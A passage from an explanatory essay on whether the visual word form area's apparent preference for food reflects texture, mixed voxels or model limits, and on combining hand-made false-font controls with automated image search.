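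For the occipital word form area, a word-selective region, these photographs showed clocks, stop signs and the fronts of buses with visible lettering, while many of those for the VWFA showed food. Texforms made from food photographs could test the study's suggestion that food and strings of letters have similar textures. If texture causes the VWFA's response to food, the region should still respond strongly to these texforms, even though people cannot recognise the food in them.

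Nearby food-selective patches could also be responsible. They lie beside face-selective areas, close to the VWFA, and the localiser that defined the region included no food. Suppose a voxel responds at 8 to food, 4 to written characters and 2 to each of faces, bodies, places and objects. The localiser would label it character-selective, although it responds twice as strongly to food. A few such voxels could bring food prototypes to the top of the region's average without affecting the voxels that do prefer words.

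The model itself may have influenced the result, because it learned its prototypes from everyday photographs, in which text is often small, and divided each photograph into a grid of only 8 by 8 positions. But the same model found lettering for the occipital word form area, so it can represent text at least when it is prominent. The weights are also an imperfect measure of how much each prototype contributes, because a prototype with a large weight can contribute little if its activation hardly varies. In one participant, the top four prototypes predicted responses in VWFA-1 with a correlation of only 0.16, which is about 2.6 per cent of the variance. All 1,000 reached 0.39, or about 15 per cent. The food photographs therefore illustrate a small part of what drives the region.

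Mixed voxels seem the most likely explanation, because the localiser could not have excluded them. Researchers could check this without a new scan by calculating each VWFA voxel's preference for food and for text, since the dataset already contains measured responses to many food photographs. If some voxels prefer food and others prefer text, the region's borders are the problem, but if the same voxels respond strongly to both, texture becomes a more plausible explanation. *Prototypes of the Mind* also built prototypes from two other vision models, so repeating the analysis with those would show whether the food result depends on DINOv3.

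### Hand-made controls and automated search

An advantage of a hand-made false font is that its designer can measure how closely it matches real letters. Each BACS-2 character has the same number of strokes as its matching letter, so stroke count cannot explain why a unit responds differently to the two. BrainTRACE's checking model only detects whether the concept is present. It would accept a painted shape in place of the word "STOP" even if the shape had half as many strokes and twice as much ink.

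Automated search is better at finding explanations that nobody has thought of. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm called XDream to evolve images that strongly activated face neurons in macaques. The image generator was not restricted to realistic objects, and people rated the resulting images low in resemblance to faces. A researcher drawing controls by hand would be unlikely to have produced them. XDream also guided its search with the neurons' own responses rather than a model's predictions of brain activity.

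The two approaches work best in sequence. A researcher can first search for images without letters that activate a supposed word region as strongly as words do. If the search repeatedly turns up rows of small closed loops, the researcher can draw a false font with as many loops as the real letters, measure how closely the two match, and show both to people in a scanner. If the region no longer responds more strongly to the letters, the loops explained its preference. If it still does, the researcher has ruled out an alternative explanation that the original false font may have left open.

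In an artificial network, the search can use the unit's actual activations, and the final test doesn't require a scanner. The search can also generate thousands of false fonts and keep those that activate the unit most, which is a much harder test than a single font chosen in advance. It has to exclude shapes that the network could classify as letters, because otherwise it will just produce letters.
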